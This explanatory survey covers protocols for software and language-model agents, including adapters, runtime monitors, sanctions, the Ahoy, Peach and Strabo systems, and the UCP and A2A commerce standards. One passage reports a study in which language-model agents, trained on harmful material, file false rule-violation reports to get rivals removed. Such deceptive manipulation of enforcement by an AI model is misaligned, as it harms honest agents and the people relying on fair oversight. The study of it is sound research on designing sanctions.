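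The same definition leaves out one violation that the receiver could detect. In the six-message Purchase, the buyer needs "dropOff" before it can pay, and only the seller creates "dropOff", by delivering. Suppose the buyer accepts, invents a drop-off place and sends Payment before the delivery. The seller has never created a "dropOff", so it has enough information to detect the false value. But the adapter checks only for contradictory values, so it accepts the message and adds it to the history. Because the seller's history now contains a drop-off place, the adapter withdraws the Deliver form, since delivering would have to create a value that already exists. All five public parameters have values, so the purchase counts as complete although the seller can no longer deliver. An adapter could prevent this by rejecting any "in" value that only the receiver could have created and that the receiver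 has not created.

Kiko's first theorem rules out such a state, but it assumes that every agent sends its messages through an adapter. Several other guarantees also depend on everybody's honesty:

| Guarantee | What happens if another agent cheats |
|---|---|
| A principal's own agent sends only permitted messages (Kiko) | It holds, because the rule for sending refers only to that agent's history |
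| A program keeps its contracts (honesty, as Bartoletti and colleagues define it) | It holds, because the definition covers every possible partner |
| No parameter has two values (safety) | It holds only within the history of each agent whose adapter discards contradictions |
| The system as a whole stays within the protocol (Kiko) | It fails |
| The agents can always still finish (liveness) | It can fail, as the false payment shows |
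| Every conversation can reach a legal end (Baldoni and colleagues) | It can fail, because every agent's design has to pass the check |
| Debtor and creditor can come to agree on what is owed (*Tosca*) | It can fail, because the theorem covers only enactments that the protocol allows |

### Dividing the work among monitors

Anyone who could see all the messages that the bank sends and receives would easily spot the unrequested transfer. A runtime monitor is a program that watches messages and compares them with the protocol. In BSPL, one monitor per agent is enough to detect every forbidden message, because the sender's history determines whether a message is correct.

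Protocols that specify the order of messages may need monitors that observe more than one agent. *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) gives the example of a group writing a paper. Alice will message Dave, the supervisor, to arrange a meeting if the experiments go well, and Carol will message Bob to arrange one if they go badly. The protocol allows only one of these messages. If both are sent, a separate monitor for each of the four agents would miss the violation, because each monitor observes only one message, which is permitted on its own. A central monitor would detect the violation, but it could become a bottleneck in a large system.

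DecAMon is an algorithm that looks for a compromise between one monitor and one per agent. It searches the protocol for critical points. Let A(e) be the set of agents involved in event e. Two events e and f form a critical point if

A(e) ∩ A(f) = ∅

and either they begin two alternative branches or f comes directly after e. No single agent takes part in both events, so a monitor that watches one agent can't tell whether both alternatives happened or whether the events happened in the wrong order. For every critical point, DecAMon therefore puts an agent from e and an agent from f under the same monitor. In the example, it can pair Alice with Carol, Alice with Bob, Dave with Carol or Dave with Bob, and the other two agents can each have a monitor of their own.

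Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi prove that with such a grouping, a central monitor would detect a violation at a critical point if and only if one of the group monitors does. Any other violation is a message that the protocol does not allow in its current state, and the monitor of an agent involved in it can detect it alone.

The result assumes that each monitor sees every message of the agents in its group. The protocol must also be deterministic, so that each event leads to only one next state, and any loop in it must contain at least one event.

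The grouping also depends on whether the protocol treats a message as one event or two. If sending and receiving are separate events, each involves only one agent, which creates many more critical points. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message, Bob receives it, Alice then sends one to Carol, and Carol receives it. DecAMon has to put all three agents under one monitor, because Bob's monitor alone can't confirm that Alice sent what Bob received. A designer who trusts the network to deliver only genuine messages can relax some of these groupings. Chopra and colleagues assume such a network throughout.

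Three of the 11 small protocols used to test DecAMon needed no grouping. DecAMon took at most 309 milliseconds on each of ten protocols. The 11th had 15 agents and 5,632 possible groupings, and DecAMon found the first in 9 milliseconds but took two minutes to list them all. These times measure how quickly DecAMon divides the agents, not how well the monitors perform on a running system.

Deciding who runs each monitor is a harder problem than finding the computing time. A bank, for example, is unlikely to let a seller's monitor read all its messages. If the agents in a group have different owners, those owners have to accept the same monitor, which brings back part of the central authority that the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

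### Why would a self-interested agent comply?

Detection matters to a cheat only if something follows from it. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, start from the question of why an agent would follow a protocol at all. Pact is a choreographic language, in which a designer writes one program for the whole interaction and a compiler turns it into a program for each role. It adds constructs for the choices that agents make, the outcomes they value and their beliefs about facts outside anyone's control. Their example is a book sale (the comments are new):

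```
let bookseller () =
    // neither side decides how good the book is
    book.quality <- world.choose(float)
    // the buyer cares about quality
    buyer.values(book.quality)
    // the buyer names a title
    send(title, seller)
    // the seller picks any price it likes
    price = seller.choose(float)
    send(price, buyer)
    // the buyer says yes or no
    if broadcast(buyer.choose(bool))
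    // if yes, they swap the book for the money
    then exchange(buyer, seller, book, price)
```

These additions turn the protocol into a game in the mathematical sense, with players, moves and payoffs. Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver in which each agent simulates the other's reasoning to a chosen depth. At depth zero, the buyer is more likely to accept a high price because it takes the price as a sign of a good book. A seller that foresees this charges a high price for any book. As the depth increases, the buyer trusts the price less. This recreates part of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a 1970 analysis of markets in which only sellers know the quality of the goods.

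An agent could use such an analysis to decide whether to take part in a protocol, but the example doesn't show whether the agent would keep to it. The final exchange is a fixed step, so the buyer can't take the book and keep the money. A designer who wanted to study cheating would have to add that choice. Pact is also at an early stage, and future work includes checking whether a protocol gives agents an incentive to be honest and proving that the translation into games is correct.

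A simple calculation shows what the missing choice would involve. Suppose the buyer has received the fig, owes a price p and cares only about money. If it doesn't pay, it suffers a penalty F with probability q. If it does pay, it may still suffer the penalty by mistake, with probability r. Paying is at least as good for the buyer when

(q − r)F ≥ p.

If a fig costs 10 and buyers who cheat face a 50% chance of punishment while honest buyers face none, the penalty must be at least 20 to deter cheating. If honest buyers face a 40% chance of punishment, the penalty must be at least 100. If honest and dishonest buyers are equally likely to be punished, no penalty is large enough.

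### Accounts and sanctions

When a payment goes missing, the seller could ask the buyer for an explanation before penalizing it, since the network may have lost the payment. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to be able to give and demand such explanations. They adopt a three-phase description in which an agent reports what it did, the other party questions it, and then passes judgment and may impose a sanction. In the fig purchase, the buyer might show the seller its instruction to the bank, and the seller could then take the matter up with the bank.

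Cranefield and Oren expect possible sanctions to make a rational agent put more effort into the goals it must answer for, while the chance to explain protects it from blame for what it couldn't control. The outcome might be a late payment, compensation or a change to the protocol rather than a punishment. Their paper is a research agenda, and the concept of accountability is unsettled. They cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organizations that found 113 different conceptions of it.

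Some pieces of such a system exist. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language for norms so that programmers can write sanctions explicitly, and applies it to a production automation system. Christie and colleagues suggest that Kiko's adapter could include standard protocols for demanding accounts, and that an agent could use the answers when deciding whom to buy from, but they leave this to future work.

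Dishonest agents can also use sanctions against other agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents competing as advertisers, chatbot services and fishing businesses. Half of each population was "good" and half "bad". Some of the bad agents had extra training on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every report removed the reported agent from the competition.

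Among the advertisers and chatbot services, the bad agents with this training filed many false reports against their competitors. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones, so r was close to q in the calculation above. The same kind of agent reported mostly real violations in the fishery, where a rival that overfished reduced everyone's catch.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its record, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the original did while removing bad agents at the same rate, though no mechanism was best in every setting. All the mechanisms relied on a platform that could remove agents, and a decentralized system may not have one.

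Message records would make some reports easier to judge. If a seller accuses a buyer of sending two different decisions for one purchase, the two messages are evidence, provided the seller can't forge them. A report that no payment arrived is harder to check, because a dishonest seller that has been paid can make the same claim as an honest one that is still waiting.

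## Can agents driven by language models be held to a protocol?

A programmer can read a few lines of Python and work out which messages the code might send. This doesn't work with a language model, which may break a rule it has been given. We can put the protocol in the model's instructions or put software between the model and the network to block forbidden messages, and Ahoy does both.

### A model that fills in forms

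In Ahoy, Joshi and colleagues replace the decision maker that a programmer writes in Kiko with a language model. The user picks a role from a list, such as Buyer in a purchase protocol, and states a goal in plain English, such as buying a pen for up to $20. Ahoy then sets up the Kiko adapter and writes the model's standing instructions. These contain the goal, the protocol in BSPL with a comment on each message, and a few lines explaining "in", "out" and "nil".

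When a message arrives or the set of allowed messages changes, Ahoy sends the model the history and a numbered list of forms. The model replies with one number and the missing values, and the adapter checks the completed message and sends it. One published prompt shows the list after a seller has quoted $4 for the pen:

| Form | Filled in by the adapter | Left for the model | Sensible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
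| rfq (request a quote) | nothing | ID, item | No, it would start a second purchase |
| completed | ID, item, price | satisfaction | No, the buyer has no pen yet |
| reject | ID, item, price | outcome, response | No, the price is well within the budget |
| accept | ID, item, price | address, response | Yes |

The protocol allows all four. The adapter keeps every other message off the list, and the model has to find the sensible one.

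### What the tests measured

Joshi and colleagues tested Ahoy with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025.

| Test | Model calls | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a pen | 4 | 20 seconds | The agent took a $4 quote over a $5 one |
| Prepare orders for shipping | 11 | 64 seconds | It requested labels and wrapping, and recognized fragile items by itself |
| Buy three items and prepare them for shipping, using two protocols at once | 20 | 70 seconds | Both protocols finished, with ten messages in each and no values mixed up |
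| Choose a delivery option (three runs) | 3 per run | 35 seconds per run | It chose express for an urgent order, and standard for a cheap one or when the user gave no preference |
| Handle a new request during a purchase | 6 | 14 seconds | It also bought a trolley, within that item's own budget |

The adapter rejected none of the model's messages, but the setup prevented some errors. The model chose from a list that already excluded forbidden messages, and it chose only one at a time, so it couldn't accept and reject in the same reply. It could still have left out a value, reused an old ID or replied in the wrong format, but apparently did none of these.

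The tests were also few. They add up to 50 model calls. If each call has an independent probability p of producing a rejected message, the chance of no rejections in 50 calls is

(1 − p)⁵⁰,

which stays above 5% for any p up to about 5.8%. At that rate, about 70% of 20-call runs would include at least one rejection. It would take about 300 clean calls to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence.

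The tests also don't show how many violations the adapter prevented, because the model never worked without it. A proper comparison would give the same model the same goals with and without the adapter. Without it, the model would have only the text of the protocol and could send anything, so counting forbidden messages would show how well it follows rules by itself. With the adapter, that count would be zero almost by construction, so we would also need to count how many purchases met the user's goal. Joshi and colleagues leave baselines, ablations and tests of other models to future work.

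Wang and colleagues compared industrial agents with and without a guard, and the result suggests that enforcement can help language models. But the guard protected a shared ledger of obligations, so we can learn little from the result about how often a model would send a forbidden message.

### Legal messages that make no sense

The adapter leaves it to the model to choose a sensible time to send "completed". In this protocol, the buyer sends "completed" to say how satisfied it is, and Ahoy treats it as the sign that the buyer has finished. If the model chose it right after the quote, the message would be fully compliant, but the buyer would be reporting its satisfaction with a pen it had not bought, and might then stop. A designer could prevent this by adding "in address" and "in outcome" to "completed", since the buyer has both only after accepting the quote and receiving the delivery.

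The model also chooses the values that go in a message. In the same prompt, the item in the buyer's request reads "pen under $20 for delivery to Raleigh, NC 27606". The model had copied the user's budget into the message, which revealed the buyer's limit to the seller before the seller quoted a price. This seller still quoted $4, but another might have used the budget to charge more, perhaps $19.

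The model must also wait when appropriate. Ahoy's standing instructions are to choose a message if one is available, and to choose none only if there are no options. A buyer always has an option because it can start another purchase. In the test with two protocols, the user's request included "Send only one rfq per item", which may be why the agent did not keep sending rfqs for vases.

Good judgment can also hide a faulty protocol. These are four messages from the protocol for the delivery test, with shortened names:

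```
// ask for standard delivery
Customer → Merchant: StandardRequest[in ID, in item, in confirmation,
                                     out standard]
// ask for express delivery
Customer → Merchant: ExpressRequest[in ID, in item, in confirmation,
                                    out express]
// pay for standard delivery
Customer → Merchant: PayStandard[in ID, in price, in standard,
                                 nil express, out payment]
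// pay for express delivery
Customer → Merchant: PayExpress[in ID, in price, in express,
                                nil standard, out payment]
```

Joshi and colleagues write that "nil" makes the two requests exclude each other, but the printed requests have no "nil", so a customer may send both. It then knows both "standard" and "express" and can't send either payment. The purchase can never finish, which means the printed protocol isn't live. The tests did not expose the fault because the model sent only one request in each run. Adding "nil express" to the first request and "nil standard" to the second would fix it.

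Slow decisions are another problem, because Kiko's guarantee assumes that the history doesn't change while the agent is deciding. A short Python function finishes almost instantly, but model calls averaged 3.5 seconds in the run with two protocols, and Ahoy's sample code allows up to 30 seconds. If a seller withdrew its offer during a call, the adapter would have to hold back the withdrawal until the model answered, or check the answer against the new history. The tests don't cover this case because none of their protocols lets a seller withdraw an offer.

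For the decisions that matter most, Joshi and colleagues suggest involving the user. An agent would ask the user before making a new commitment, such as accepting an offer, but not before carrying out one it had already made, such as paying for goods it had received.

### Peach and Strabo

Few companies write their protocols in BSPL, so these methods will be more useful if they also work with the protocols companies use. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) presents an adapter for Langshaw, the higher-level language in which designers give roles priority over particular values. As in Kiko, the adapter lists the actions the agent may take, and the agent chooses one. The chosen action stays pending until the adapter determines whether it succeeded.

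The same agent code can run with a shared server or direct messages. Suppose a buyer tries to accept an item at 100 while the seller tries to quote 90. Both actions would set the price, and the seller has priority.

| Infrastructure | What happens |
|---|---|
| A server that collects actions and settles them in batches | If both are in one batch, the quote succeeds and the acceptance fails, and the buyer can then accept at 90 |
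| A server that settles each action as it arrives | Whichever arrives first succeeds, so the buyer may end up paying 100 |
| Direct messages between the agents | The buyer must ask the seller for permission to set the price, and the seller can send its own quote instead |

Chopra and colleagues present the choice of infrastructure as a matter of configuration, which it is for the programmer. Changing the infrastructure leaves the agent's code the same but may change the price, so the principals might care about the choice much more than the programmer does.

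In June 2026, Christie and colleagues applied Peach to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Their method, Strabo, covers checkout, where the two roles are Platform, which acts for the shopper, and Business, which is the shop. The core of their Langshaw version, with some attributes left out, is:

```
do
  // the shopper's side submits the whole order
  Platform: Create(cid, line_items, buyer)
  // the shop confirms it and works out the total
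  Business: Created(cid, Create, id, totals)
  // the shopper's side pays
  Platform: Complete(cid, Created, id, payment_data)
  // the shop places the order
  Business: Completed(cid, Complete, order)
  // or the shopper's side cancels
  Platform: Cancel(cid, Created, id)
```

An action that names another action can happen only after that action, so the Platform can't complete a checkout before the shop has confirmed it. In UCP, a Create request has no identifier until the shop assigns one in its reply, but the Langshaw version needs one from the start, so it adds "cid".

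A Peach agent playing Platform completed checkouts with Google's sample shop server. A proxy translated its actions into the web requests the server expects, so nobody had to change the server. The agent took 97 lines of code and the proxy 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. The counts for the agent and proxy exclude the adapter, which did much of the work.

The demonstration shows only a limited form of interoperation. The Peach agent ran ordinary code, not a language model. The agent and the proxy shared a synchronization server that kept a single record of the checkout, so their messages could not cross as they would between fully decentralized agents. Christie and colleagues leave a version without the server to future work.

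### An Update that arrives too late

UCP relies on the Platform to wait for each reply but doesn't state this requirement. An order for figs at 10 each shows what can happen if the Platform doesn't wait. The shopper first orders one fig, then changes the order to three.

| Event | Order the shopper's agent intends | Order in the shop's records |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout is ready to complete | 1 fig for 10 | 1 fig for 10 |
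| The agent sends Update, changing the order to 3 figs | 3 figs for 30 | 1 fig for 10 |
| The agent sends Complete without waiting | 3 figs for 30 | 1 fig for 10 |
| Complete arrives first | 3 figs for 30 | 1 fig for 10, order placed |
| Update arrives | 3 figs for 30 | 1 fig for 10, too late to change |

The shop can't detect the mistake from the Complete request. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the official specification of this procedure, has the Platform send the checkout's ID and the payment details in this request, but not the items. It also makes a completed checkout immutable, so the shop can't apply the late Update. The agent can discover the mistake from the shop's reply, but by then the order exists.

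Christie and colleagues derived this race from the specification and didn't produce it in a run. A later draft of UCP discourages Platforms from sending an Update while the shop is processing a Complete. That helps with an Update sent after the Complete, but in this race the Platform sent the Update first.

The Langshaw version has no Update. To change the order, the agent cancels the checkout and creates another for three figs. It can't complete the new checkout until the shop has confirmed those three figs, so a delayed message can't put the wrong items in the order. But the shop can't tell whether a shopper who cancels has left or is only changing the order.

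Christie and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps Update and gives each change a version number. The number alone would not prevent the race, because if the newer version is late, the shop will act on the last one it received and still sell one fig. The Complete request would also have to name the version the shopper wants.

The simplest remedy is for the Platform to wait. Waiting does little harm in an ordinary checkout, and a developer used to web requests may build it in without thinking. But an agent built by somebody else might not wait, so the rule should be in the specification.

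### What UCP tests

UCP's designers want shops and shopping agents to work together without a custom connection for each pair. UCP's documentation lists Google, Shopify, Walmart and Amazon among its developers, and stresses that shops keep control of their business logic and remain legally responsible for the sale. Handa's (2026) Google slides, *Universal Commerce Protocol*, cite forecasts that agents could handle 10–25% of US online shopping by 2030.

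A shop publishes a profile of what it supports. Shopify storefronts, for example, list the version dated 25 August 2026 in theirs. Software checks each request and response against a schema, a formal description of the data, but the rules about behaviour are in prose, with words like "MUST" and "SHOULD" to show which are compulsory.

Some of these rules restrict values, which BSPL can't do. Suppose a shop lists a subtotal of 10, shipping of 5 and a total of 18 instead of 15. Under BSPL, a buyer's agent could pay and still comply. UCP forbids the Platform to complete such a checkout without the user, and recommends that it reject the checkout or ask the buyer to review it.

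UCP also limits what a language model may do. The shop's checkout logic must be deterministic. The shopper's agent may add items and choose an address, but it must then hand over to a trusted, deterministic screen where the user reviews and places the order. The exception is an extension that lets users authorize purchases by agents in advance. By default, a person makes the commitment, much as Joshi and colleagues recommend. This gives less protection to users who click without reading.

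The official tests for UCP run against a live shop server, whatever language the server is written in. *Test Your UCP Implementation*, an open-source tool that follows the structure of the official suite, advertises 42 tests, but the ones it lists add up to 34. Eleven cover the life of a checkout, including whether a finished one stays unchanged, and one covers repeated Create requests. None of the listed tests covers an Update that overlaps with a Complete. All of them test the shop, but the language model is usually on the shopper's side.

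A shop can therefore pass every test and still sell one fig to a shopper who wanted three. A test suite also checks only a sample of behaviour before deployment, while an adapter like Kiko's checks each message as the agent sends it. The two could be used together, since a shopping agent behind an adapter would still need a shop that responds correctly.

### Is Agent2Agent only delegation?

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google also started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is more general. It lets one agent give another a task, such as planning a delivery route, and follow its progress. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardizes four things: the task, the messages about it, the results, and a card describing an agent.

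This design suits work that may take a long time. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a client can disconnect and ask about a task hours later. If the working agent needs a credential or a person's approval, it pauses the task and reports what it needs, but pausing doesn't grant any authorization. A2A's designers keep the official message format definitions in a single machine-readable file so that implementations stay consistent.

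Conformance in A2A mostly concerns these formats and operations. A test kit for version 0.3.0 separates compulsory requirements from optional ones and uses the agent's card to determine which optional features to test. For version 1.0, Ghumare recommends a web tool that shows an agent's raw messages with a validation report, and a testing kit that the project runs on its own software.

None of this depends on the business meaning of the messages. If a seller offers a fig at 10 and the buyer's agent replies, in the text of a message, that it accepts the fig at 8, the reply can still be a valid A2A message. Ghumare acknowledges a related gap: an agent's card describes its skills only through names, tags and examples, so a client needs a language model or its own rules to decide which agent suits a task.

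Joshi and colleagues criticize A2A for reducing all communication to a single act, delegation. They argue that an agent can't simply delegate to another that works for somebody else. Part of this seems unfair, because in version 1.0 an agent can reject a task, and a client asked for authorization can negotiate or refuse. UCP can also run on top of A2A and supply the messages for shopping, and Christie and colleagues themselves call the two protocols complementary.

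The criticism is right about A2A used alone, because A2A has no rule that an acceptance must match an offer. Two companies whose agents trade through A2A need another protocol to provide that rule, or they will end up with private agreements of the kind that cause hidden coupling.

Christie and colleagues add that A2A describes task states in prose and leaves it unclear whether a cancelled task can resume. They cite the version they consulted in August 2025, before version 1.0, so this may no longer hold. They suggest modelling the task states in Langshaw, as they did with checkout. If the designers decided to forbid resuming a cancelled task, an adapter could then block an agent from doing so.
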